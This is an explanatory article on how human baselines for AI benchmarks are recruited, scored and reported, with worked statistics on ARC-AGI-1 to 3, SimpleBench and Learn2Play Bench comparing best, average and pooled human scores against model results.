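Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", but an ID check doesn't stop someone from using a chatbot. Testing people in person works better, and so does choosing tasks that are hard to hand to a chatbot. It takes seconds to paste 16 words from Connections into a chatbot, but nobody has time to describe a moving screen to one during a two-minute game. Ying and colleagues also recorded all gameplay so they could look for suspicious behaviour afterwards. For slower online tasks, researchers can record whether participants typed or pasted their text, and ask them at the end whether they used AI, promising that the answer won't affect their pay.

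### What a report should state

McCaslin and colleagues developed their reporting standard with advice from 23 experts. Its questions about human baselines cover three points: the sample and its recruitment, the human scores and any differences from the AI test, and how the researchers got people to perform well. A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical. These questions apply equally to a word game and a test of dangerous capabilities.

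| | Connections study | GameWorld | AI GameStore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and recruitment | 17 unpaid peers, with age range and experience | Two computer science postgraduates, with experience | 106 people from Prolific, with average age and gender |
| Human scores | Full distribution for each group, but not for each person | Both people's scores, by type of game | Median for each game |
| Differences from the AI test | Shorter instructions, drop-down menus | Same limit on actions | Same game time, but pauses for models |
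| Getting people to perform well | Instructions shown in full, leaderboard | Practice for one student | Instructions published with the code |

Even a weak panel can be reported well. GameWorld's human baseline comes from two people, and Ouyang and colleagues say so, which lets readers decide how much weight to give it. But they don't say how they found the students, whether they paid them, or what instructions they gave. The Connections study gives more detail but leaves out whether there was a time limit and whether players could look words up.

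These gaps limit what a reader can conclude from a human score. If a paper doesn't mention pay or time, a low score may mean that participants found the task hard or that they rushed. If it doesn't mention exclusions, the panel may include everyone who started or only those who did well enough to finish. If an online study doesn't check for AI use, its high scores may come from participants who used a chatbot.

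Publishing each person's anonymous results can fill some of these gaps later. Ying and colleagues released the human data for their ten public games, so others can calculate an average instead of a median, or see how much participants differed. But even a record of every key press can't show whether a participant who stopped trying after a minute was bored, confused or convinced that the game was impossible, so researchers have to ask participants about this on the day of the study.

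## How best-human and average-human scores are computed

When a study is over, researchers have a record of who solved what, and they have to reduce it to one or two numbers. Suppose $n$ people each tried the same $J$ items. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ solved item $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each person's score is the share of items they solved:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}x_{ij} .$$

In these terms, the best-human and average-human scores are

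$$\text{best}=\max_i s_i ,\qquad \text{average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i .$$

The pooled human score, which counts the items that at least $k$ people have solved, is

$$\text{pooled}_k=\frac{1}{J}\times\left(\text{number of items with }\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{ij}\ge k\right).$$

Some benchmarks also measure how many moves people need. A median number of moves can include only the people who finished, since the others have no final count. If $r$ people finished and their counts from lowest to highest are $a_1\le a_2\le\dots\le a_r$, the upper median is

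$$b=a_{\lfloor r/2\rfloor+1} ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If ten people try a level and four of them finish it, in 30, 40, 50 and 80 moves, then $b$ is 50. That is the count of a middling finisher. A middling member of the whole panel didn't finish at all.

The ARC-AGI series has used all of these scores. Two people attempted the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that they scored 97% and 98% individually and solved all 100 tasks between them.

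| Score | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 98% | The stronger of the two people |
| Average human | 97.5% | Both people's typical performance |
| Pooled, at least one person | 100% | Whether anyone could solve each task |
| Pooled, at least two people | 95% | Whether both could solve each task |

These scores are close together because both people were excellent. In most panels the best and average scores are much further apart, so a benchmark has to specify which one it reports. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 2022, was an early benchmark that reported both. Later summaries can leave out which score they mean. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that GPT-4 did about as well as "the human" or better on 17 of 23 especially hard BIG-bench tasks, which doesn't make clear whether it was compared with the average rater or the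 best one.

### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and 1,729 strangers

*H-ARC* measured people on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with a much larger panel, 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each normally received five tasks, drawn at random from either the 400 training tasks or the 400 harder evaluation tasks. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described their solution adequately. About ten people tried each evaluation task, with these results:

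| Attempts allowed | Average human | Pooled, at least one person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The study labels the right-hand column "best", but those scores are pooled from hundreds of people who each saw a handful of tasks, not achieved by any one person. By the formula above, the best-human score would be 100%, because 33.8% of participants solved every evaluation task they tried (16.7% solved none). With only five tasks per person, the best-human score is nearly useless, since a large panel will almost always include someone who gets all five right.

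The average is uncertain because 242 of the 946 people in the evaluation group left before finishing. The three-attempt average would have been 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, but even the higher one is far below the two testers' 97% and 98%, so the dropouts can't explain the size of the gap.

Easier tasks can't explain the difference either. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the second version of the benchmark, notes that people have generally found the public evaluation tasks easier than the private ones. The difference must come mostly from who took part and how hard they tried. *H-ARC* describes its average as what a typical Mechanical Turk worker achieves at that rate of pay, rather than a universal measure of human ability.

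The table ARC Prize (2025) published at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 includes both kinds of score. For ARC-AGI-1, it lists 98% for a human panel ("at least 2 humans") and 64.2% for the human average. According to a note below the table, all scores allow two attempts. However, 64.2% is the three-attempt average from *H-ARC*, and the two-attempt average is 60.2%.

The 98% is harder to trace. It matches the score of the better of the two people who tested the private tasks. But according to the same note, the human results for ARC-AGI-1 come from the public tasks, and the two-attempt pooled score in *H-ARC* also rounds to 98%. So the number is either one person's score or the pooled score of hundreds of people. It can't be the share of private tasks that both testers solved, which was 95%.

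### ARC-AGI-2: a 100% that belongs to nobody

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the puzzles harder. Each puzzle shows a few solved examples, then one or more test grids to complete. Between November 2024 and May 2025, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person over 515 sessions of 90 minutes each. Participants came from many occupations and attempted randomly assigned puzzles alone on computers. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between participants' results and their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

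The launch table gives this panel two scores, a pooled score of 100% and an average of 60%. The pooled score counts a puzzle as solved if at least two people solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize dropped the puzzles that didn't meet this requirement, so the pooled score would have been 100% however well or badly people did on the remaining puzzles.

The entry rule was also a little weaker than the headline claim, because a puzzle could pass the first screening without anyone solving all of it. At least two people had to solve one or more of its test grids, and about a third of the puzzles tested had more than one test grid. Chollet and colleagues add that two testers later completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets, which would remove this weakness.

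No best-human score exists for ARC-AGI-2. Models take 120 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps hidden except from a few outside companies during testing. People spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each test grid. At that pace, one person would need more than four and a half hours, or three full sessions, for 120 puzzles. Because puzzles were assigned at random, it is very unlikely that anyone tried them all.

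### Why the average ranges from 53% to 75%

When people try different items, the average human score depends on how researchers weight the items. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten try a hard one and four solve it. Pooling all the attempts gives 6 successes out of 12, or 50%. Averaging the two puzzles' success rates gives (100% + 40%) / 2 = 70%.

This is one reason why several averages are in circulation for the same panel:

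| Average | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 62% | All 13,405 attempts at test grids, including puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 66% | Attempts at test grids, apparently in the puzzles it kept |
| 75% | The puzzles it kept, apparently with equal weight for each puzzle |
| 60% | The semi-private puzzles, according to the launch table |

The puzzles it kept include many easy training-set puzzles, which don't count towards a model's official score. Including them makes the 66% and the 75% higher than people's scores on the semi-private puzzles.

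An outside reading of the technical report gives an even lower average. One of the report's charts shows that about 4.8 people on average solved each semi-private puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that about 9 or 10 people tried each puzzle. Dividing 4.8 by 10 and by 9 gives an average of 48% to 53%.

But 9 or 10 people per puzzle is probably too many. The 13,405 attempts were spread over 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 per grid. Chollet and colleagues also say that 2 to 10 people tried each puzzle in the final set, so an average of 9 or 10 would require almost every puzzle to have had the maximum. The estimate of 9 or 10 may come from dividing the attempts by the 1,417 puzzles in the summary, which gives 9.5 but counts a person twice if the puzzle had two grids. If about 7.3 people tried each semi-private puzzle, the average was 66%. ARC Prize's 60% therefore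 seems more plausible than 53%, although ARC Prize doesn't explain how it calculated that number.

The choice between the pooled score and the average matters more than these uncertainties. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading team in ARC Prize's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize built the private set to be as hard for people as the semi-private set, to within one percentage point. The team's system scored below the human panel's pooled 100% but far above every estimate of the average person's score.

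### Does the pay reward skipping?

Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study earned a flat fee of $115 to $150 per session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. Critics object that this pays people to skip hard puzzles and look for easy ones. A puzzle that takes two minutes and has an 80% chance of success earns an average of $2 a minute, while one that takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance earns 25 cents a minute.

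Chollet and colleagues count any puzzle that a person viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after ten seconds counts as a failure and lowers the average. Skipping also makes it harder for a puzzle to pass the two-person rule, which would lead ARC Prize to drop some solvable puzzles but not to include unsolvable ones.

Some evidence suggests that most people didn't exploit the system this way. Chollet and colleagues observed that most participants worked through the puzzles in order, as instructed, and that those who solved more puzzles per minute also tended to solve a larger share of the puzzles they tried. Heavy skipping would have made people faster but less accurate. The evidence isn't conclusive, since talented people are both fast and accurate whether or not they skip.

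ARC Prize kept a similar payment scheme for ARC-AGI-3, and this time it found that a few participants rushed through the games and abandoned difficult ones to try more of the easy ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excludes their sessions. But these participants may have understood the incentives well, since a bonus per solved game favours easy games when time is fixed.

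The exclusion would not have removed milder versions of the same behaviour. Participants could spend 20 minutes on a game before staff asked them to wrap up, yet the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for a successful one. Many people evidently gave up long before they had to. To measure what people can do with real effort, researchers could assign each person three games and pay more for each one solved, so that moving on early would gain them nothing.

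*H-ARC* avoided this problem by giving people a fixed set of five tasks with no time limit on any task. But solving one more task raised the expected bonus by at most 20 cents, so they had little financial reason to keep working on a hard one.

### ARC-AGI-3: who played, and for how much

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 games. ARC Prize tested people three times a week at a centre in San Francisco and never mentioned AI to them. Its documents give slightly different figures for the study:

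| | Technical report, April 2026 | Post on human performance, April 2026 | Post on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 | 458 | About 500 |
| Flat fee per session | $115 to $140 | About $130 | $115 |
| Bonus per finished game | $5 | $5 | $5 |

The pay figures of $130 and $115 are compatible because the fee varied, with $130 close to the middle of the range and $115 at the bottom. The choice of figure affects cost comparisons, though. ARC Prize divided $115 by nine games to get its human cost of $12.78 per attempted game. With a fee of $140, the cost would be $15.56.

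"About 500" is a reasonable rounding of 486. The documents don't explain why the 458 figure is 28 people lower. It might leave out the people whose sessions ARC Prize excluded, or come from an earlier count. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

The number of players per game also varies. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, exactly ten people tried each game. But in the data for the 25 public games that ARC Prize released in April, 24 games have between 10 and 15 players, and one, lp85, has 54. Across all 414 games considered for the benchmark, the average is only about seven attempts per game, probably because ARC Prize dropped some candidates early.

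### The score for a level

If $b$ is the human reference and $m$ is the model's number of actions, the model's score on a level is

$$S=\left(\frac{b}{m}\right)^2 .$$

When the reference is 10 actions, a model scores 25% if it takes 20 actions and 1% if it takes 100. It scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers the plain ratio too lenient. Without the square, a model that needs twice as many actions as a person would still get half the points. ARC Prize wants to distinguish a player who understands the game from one who tries everything until something works. It took the idea of combining success and efficiency in one number from a robot navigation measure that rewards reaching the destination by a short route.

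The levels of a game then count in proportion to their position. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l} .$$

Early levels are meant to teach the controls, and a player can sometimes pass them by luck, so ARC Prize gives them less weight. In a game with five levels, a model that matches the human reference on the first four and fails the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 66.7%. The formulas in the technical report use five levels, but the report requires at least six in every game, and the public games have six to ten. A model that fails only the last level loses 29% of the score in a game with six levels and 18% in a game with ten.

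Scoring each level separately keeps a long level from outweighing the short ones. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five. If ARC Prize added up the actions across all levels, a player who was 10% less efficient on level 6 would lose as much as one who took twice as many actions on level 1.

A cap limits what a model can gain by beating the human reference. Without one, a model that found a 2-action shortcut through a 20-action level would score (20/2)² = 100, or 10,000%, which would outweigh its other scores. The final benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

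### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, $b$ was the second-lowest number of actions a tester needed to complete the level. ARC Prize wanted a strong human standard, but not one set by a single outlier. In April, it changed $b$ to the upper median among testers who completed the level.

The reason was that, on at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without knowing which option led to the shortest route. A player who chose wrongly couldn't achieve the minimum number of actions, however well they played afterwards. With a very tight reference, one unlucky guess could dominate the score. A median is a looser reference, because about half the people who finished needed at least that many actions.

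In the example with four finishers, who took 30, 40, 50 and 80 actions, the change raises $b$ from 40 to 50. A model that needs 50 actions would score 64% before the change and 100% after it.

Changing the reference from the second-best count to the upper median makes no difference on levels that only two or three people completed. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle counts, so with two finishers the upper median is the higher count, which is also the second-best. With three finishers, the middle count is again the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people reached the end, so the reference is unchanged for the last level, which has the greatest weight.

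ARC Prize raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115% at the same time, though a game's total still can't exceed 100%. It had noticed that a player could beat the reference easily on nearly every level and still miss 100% because of one mediocre level. Suppose a player reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game and scores 70% on the last. Under the old cap, the game score was

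$$\frac{10\times 1+5\times 0.7}{15}=90\% ,$$

and under the new one it is

$$\frac{10\times 1.15+5\times 0.7}{15}=100\% .$$

A player reaches the cap by using 7% fewer actions than the reference, which isn't hard for a good player. A game score can't exceed what the completed levels are worth, so a model can't make up for an unfinished last level by using fewer actions on the others.

Under the new cap, a model can score 100% without matching or beating the reference on every level, although ARC Prize still describes that score as proof that it did. The player in the example scored 100% despite taking about 20% more actions than the reference on the last level. ARC Prize estimates that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but most models scored so low in April that hardly any change to the reference would have helped them much.

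ARC Prize also calculates the reference separately for each level, so it doesn't represent any one person. The middle player on level 3 may never have finished level 4. Nearly everyone contributes to the reference for level 1, but only players who finished all the earlier levels contribute to the last one.

The technical report describes an even more composite standard, the "best first-run playthrough", which combines the lowest action count for each level from any player. If one person needs 10 and 30 actions for two levels and another needs 20 and 15, the composite needs 10 + 15 = 25, while the two people needed 40 and 35 in total. ARC Prize doesn't use this standard to score models, and it isn't a best-human score.

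### How many people finish a game

ARC Prize's headline is that humans can solve 100% of the games. The public data give a fuller picture, since they list the number of plays and of complete solutions for each of the 25 public games. Here are some of them:

| Game | Plays | Finished every level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| wa30 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
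| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

People finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). The share is 45% if lp85, which has far more plays than the others, is left out, or if every game counts equally. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the plays ended with a complete solution. ARC Prize deliberately made these 25 public games easier than the hidden games on which it scores models, so the rate for the hidden games may be lower.

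Still, a person can understand a game without finishing it. Of the 14 people who played bp35, which has nine levels, only two finished, but at least eight others completed six or more levels. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 1,614 completed levels across 340 sessions with the public games. The 342 plays in the released data offered 2,543 levels in total, so people completed about 63% of them.

The same panel thus has a pooled score of 100%, but it finished 42% of its games and about 63% of its levels. Only the pooled score appears on the benchmark's website. ARC Prize's *Task wa30* lists "Humans" at 100% in the same table as the models, although nine of 14 people didn't finish the game.

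### What a "two of ten" rule lets through

ARC Prize requires two players to succeed at a game and calls this the minimum threshold for "easy for humans", but two successes are poor evidence that a game is easy.

Suppose only one person in ten can finish a particular game. Among ten randomly chosen testers, the chance that nobody finishes is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The chance that exactly one does is $10\times0.1\times0.9^9$, or about 39%. The game passes in all other cases:

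$$1-0.9^{10}-10\times0.1\times0.9^{9}\approx 26\% .$$

The same calculation for other games gives:

| Share of people who can finish the game | Chance of passing with ten testers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

If a designer tested 100 games that only one person in ten can finish, about 26 of them would pass. More testers make the rule easier to pass. With 14 testers, the number who played bp35, such a game's chance of passing rises from 26% to 42%. Games that failed went back to their developers, who revised them using recordings of where people got stuck. The revisions probably made many of them easier, but this process also gave some games another chance to pass by luck.

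The number of very hard games that got in depends on how many were among the candidates. According to the outside reading of the ARC-AGI-2 technical report, more than 300 candidate puzzles were each solved by fewer than two people. With that many, some equally hard puzzles probably passed because two people who could solve them happened to try them. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize points out that five or more people typically finished a game, which is true of 16 of the 25 public games. A rule requiring at least five out of ten people to finish would have supported the word "easy" much better, because a game that one person in ten can finish would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

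### The dispute over the scoring

Critics of ARC-AGI-3 object most to the launch comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for the leading models. The two figures aren't on the same scale, as The Decoder also pointed out at the time.

Putting people on the models' scale would require scoring each participant as if they were a model. On the level that four of ten people finished in 30, 40, 50 and 80 actions, with the current reference of 50, the two fastest would get the maximum of 115%, the third 100%, the slowest (50/80)² = 39%, and the other six 0%. The average would be 37%. With the original reference of 40 and the old cap, it would have been 29%.

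Critics' rough estimates of the average person's score on the benchmark, based on published charts and summary figures, range from about 27% to 80%. For the public games, anyone can calculate the average by running the scoring formula on the recordings of all 342 plays, which ARC Prize has released. ARC Prize could report the result next to the 100%, as it did with the average for ARC-AGI-2.

A lower human baseline wouldn't have changed the conclusion in March, because the best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%, far below even a human average of 27%. The choice of baseline matters much more for recent models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the plainer of ARC Prize's two harnesses, which is clearly below 100% but may well be higher than an average participant's score.

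Critics also think that squaring the ratio exaggerates small differences. Squaring can change which of two models scores higher. If one model matches the human reference on levels worth half the points and fails the rest, it scores 50%. If another finishes every level with 1.5 times the human number of actions, it scores 44%, but would score 67% without the square. Whether it is better to play half the levels well or all of them a little inefficiently is a matter of judgement, and the formula reflects ARC Prize's view.

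In practice, this choice mattered less than either side expected. ARC Prize had predicted that models would still need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. In September, it reported that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person or fewer. When $m$ is close to $b$, the score is close to 100% with or without the square, so models differ mainly in how many levels they finish.

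Another complaint is that the cap hides how far a model is ahead of people. A model that needs half as many actions as the reference gets the same 115% for a level as one that needs 7% fewer. This limitation follows from the benchmark's purpose, which is to measure how far models still are from human performance. When a model gets that far, ARC Prize reports the action counts separately, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

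## How precise a score from a small panel is

A panel's score depends partly on who happened to take part. Another group recruited in the same way would have produced a different number, and the standard error estimates how different. If $n$ people took part and their scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With a standard deviation of 8 points, nine people give a standard error of 2.7 points. Halving it would take 36 people.

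Researchers usually turn the standard error into a 95% confidence interval:

$$\text{average}\pm t\times\text{SE} .$$

If researchers repeated the study many times with new people, about 95% of the confidence intervals would contain the population's average. The multiplier $t$ is close to 2 for large panels but much higher for tiny ones, because a tiny panel also gives a poor estimate of how much scores vary. If nine people's scores have a standard deviation of 8, the population's standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 5 to 15.

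| People | Multiplier $t$ | Interval if the standard deviation is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ± 72 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 9.9 |
| 9 | 2.31 | ± 6.1 |
| 15 | 2.14 | ± 4.4 |
| 30 | 2.05 | ± 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.98 | ± 1.6 |

The two people who attempted the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. These scores are so close that even with a multiplier of 12.7, the confidence interval runs from 91% to 104%. The upper end exceeds the maximum possible score because the formula assumes a bell curve, which has no maximum. The lower end is far above the 60% that Mechanical Turk workers averaged on the public tasks with two attempts. The interval accounts for chance in drawing these two people from a population of similar people, but it can't correct for a panel that is much better at puzzles than the public.

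### More questions or more people

A designer with only five participants may hope to make up for it by giving each of them hundreds of questions. This helps, but only up to a point. Suppose people's true abilities have a standard deviation of $\tau$, their average accuracy is $p$, and each of $n$ people answers $J$ randomly chosen questions. Then, approximately,

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{nJ} .$$

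The second term is the luck of individual questions, and it shrinks as $J$ grows. The first is the luck of who took part, and no number of questions reduces it. With $\tau$ at 8 points and $p$ at 80%, the results are:

| People | Questions each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 2.5 |

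Twenty people with 25 questions each give a more precise average than five people with 1,000 each, for a tenth of the answers.

### Nine people and SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, often with trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Nine people answered some of the questions and averaged 83.7%.

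SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%.

The page gives the average human score but not the spread. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 78% to 90%. Claude Fable's 81.9% is well inside that interval, so the 1.8-point gap doesn't show that people were better. A model score of 85.5%, 1.8 points above the human average, wouldn't have shown that the model was better either.

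The real interval is probably wider. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's page that warns its source couldn't be rechecked, reports that each person answered 25 random questions. That can't be exactly right for everyone, because no whole number of correct answers out of 225 comes to 83.7%. On 25 questions, the scores of equally able people would have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points from luck alone. If the overall standard deviation is 8, true ability would have a standard deviation of only about 3 points, which is very little for nine strangers. If it were 8 instead, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 11, and the interval would run from 75% to 92%.

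Tabbit also lists scores from September 8, 2026, which are the most recent in the table below. The oldest come from the leaderboard that SimpleBench published in November 2025.

| Model | Leaderboard date | Score | Difference from the nine people |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | November 2025 | 41.7% | −42.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% | −7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% | −1.8 |
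| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% | −0.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% | +2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% | +2.9 |

The June date for Claude Fable 5 comes from Doroshenko, who tracks new benchmark leaders in a newsletter. Nine people were plenty to show that o1-preview was far behind the average person. Whether they were enough to show that Gemini 3 Pro was behind depends on how much the nine people's scores varied, because its 76.4% is just outside the narrower interval and inside the wider one. The last four models' scores are inside both intervals. Claude Fable 5.1 may well be better than the average person at these questions, but a panel of nine is too small to show it.

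### Error bars for people and for models

Claude Fable's 81.9% has a different kind of error, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. SimpleBench averages five runs to reduce this error. Even if every answer independently had an 81.9% chance of being right, the standard error of that average would be only 1.2 points. In practice it is probably smaller, because models get many questions right every time or wrong every time.

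Fifty runs would narrow the interval over runs further, but that interval only describes how precisely researchers know this one model's score on these questions. Its human counterpart would come from one person taking the same test repeatedly without remembering it. The interval over people, by contrast, generalizes to people who never took the test. Its counterpart for models would be an interval over many different models, which is of little use to someone who wants to know about Claude Fable.

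A chart that shows model and human error bars side by side can mislead, because the bars measure different kinds of uncertainty. The model's bar is usually short, which makes its score look more trustworthy than the human score.

A model with a precisely measured average can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its tasks into families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. Even rare errors add up, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each of four independent prompts correctly gets all four right 89% of the time.

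The choice of questions is another source of error. If SimpleBench had used 213 different questions of the same kind, Claude Fable's score would typically change by a few points because the new set would happen to be slightly harder or easier. Repeating the runs or testing more people doesn't reduce this error. The error matters for a claim about everyday reasoning in general, but not for a claim about these 213 questions.

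### Why the best score rises with the size of the panel

An average from a larger panel is more precise, but it isn't systematically higher or lower. The best score is different, because each additional person is another chance to beat the record. The highest of $n$ scores is below some value $x$ only if all $n$ of them are. If $F(x)$ is the share of the population that scores below $x$, then

$$\Pr(\text{best}<x)=F(x)^n .$$

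For scores that follow a bell curve, this determines how far above the mean the best score is on average. The last column is an invented example with a population mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.

| People | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.2 |
| 13 | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 18.2 |

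Thirteen people completed Epoch AI's board-game study. In the example, a model that scores 17 would beat the expected best score among 13 people but score below the expected best among 30, even though the model and the population are the same.

For any continuous distribution of scores, not just a bell curve, the best of $n$ people scores higher, on average, than a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the population. That is 83% for a panel of five and 97% for a panel of 30. Readers therefore need to know the size of the panel to judge how demanding a "best human" standard is.

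The best score also varies from panel to panel. Two panels of ten people from the population in the example would typically have best scores two or three points apart. The top scorer has usually had some luck too. If half of the variance in scores comes from luck, the person who scored 16.2 would on average score about 13.1 on a second, equally difficult test.

These effects help to explain the claim on an earlier SimpleBench page that people "can score 90%+". If the average is 83.7% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the best of nine people would be expected to score about 96%, so some people can score over 90% even though the average person doesn't.

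ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the human reference in ARC-AGI-3, which made the reference stricter on levels that more people finished. If players' efficiency follows a bell curve, the second-best of ten finishers is on average one standard deviation better than the mean. With only two finishers, the second-best is the worse of the two, on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. The median, which ARC Prize uses now, depends much less on how many people finished.

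### Learn2Play Bench: the best of 21 to 30 students

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on 20 text games with hidden rules. They designed the rules to be new or contrary to common sense, so players have to learn them from experience. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. Ten games stay the same in every playthrough, and the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the rules.

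Players get five playthroughs of most games and ten of each of the five hardest, which together count for half of the overall score. Li and colleagues express each result as a percentage of a reference score, which is the best possible score if they could prove it and an estimate otherwise. A player's peak is their highest score in any playthrough, and their mean is the average over all playthroughs.

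Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. They used the same interface as the models and were paid for taking part, with a reward for the highest scores. They couldn't use AI or write code, whereas most of the models could write code because they ran in OpenCode, a programming harness with file and command-line tools. In *Model Auditor*, a game about predicting the behaviour of an unfamiliar machine, Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the hidden rules.

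| | Peak | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game (Human Top-1) | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Best three students in each game (Human Top-3) | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five students in each game (Human Top-5) | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top-performing people reach higher peaks than the best models. This is true of the first row, but Human Top-3 is a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Human Top-5 is also behind GPT-6 Astra. The average student's peak of 43.6 is higher than only one of the study's 31 combinations of model and software, GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. That average may slightly understate how well people can do, because students needed to complete only the first playthrough to be included. But the average is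 more than 36 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, a gap too large to be explained by a few students who stopped early.

For Human Top-1, Li and colleagues chose the student with the highest peak in each game, so up to 20 different students may have contributed. They chose each student by the same score they then reported. With 21 to 30 players, the best is expected to score about two standard deviations above the average player even if the differences between players are pure luck.

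In *PrimordialSoup*, where players discover chemical recipes, the chosen student had a perfect score from the first playthrough. GPT-6 Astra also reached a perfect score in all three of its trials, but took until the third playthrough on average. The student may have been brilliant or lucky, and a panel of more than 20 is likely to include someone who is either.

Students and models also had very different numbers of tries. If 25 students play a game five times each, Human Top-1 is the highest score in 125 playthroughs. A model plays each game in three separate trials, and its published peak is the average of the three trials' best scores, each the highest of five.

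Taking the model's best trial in each game would make the comparison more even. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.7 points between trials for Claude Opus 5.5's overall peak. If its results varied equally in all 20 games, the standard deviation in a single game would be about 10 points, and the best of three trials would average almost 9 points above their mean. Claude Opus 5.5 would then score about 89 and overtake Human Top-1. If nearly all of the variation came from one or two games, the gain would be only two or three points and people would stay ahead. Equal treatment could therefore easily erase people's lead of 4.2 points, even with three trials against more than 20 students. Li and colleagues sensibly attach no error bars to the Human Top-k groups and don't treat them as repeated trials.

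Claude Opus 5.5's mean score is 7.5 points higher than Human Top-1's mean of 53.5. But Li and colleagues selected students for a single high score, so this lead doesn't show that the model was more consistent than the most consistent students. Selecting the students with the highest means would raise the human mean, possibly by a lot.

### Do people explore more?

Li and colleagues suggest that people reach high peak scores because they try more varied strategies. In the games that stay the same between playthroughs, they measured how similar the order of actions was from one playthrough to the next, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average similarity was 0.54 for the three best students in each game and 0.66 for models. After a playthrough that went worse than the previous one, people reached a personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for models.

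The second result is weak. It comes from 13 of 39 setbacks for people and 52 of 238 for models. Even if the setbacks were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +27 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't independent, because the same players appear repeatedly. Choosing students by their peaks also favours those who recovered from a setback with a new record.

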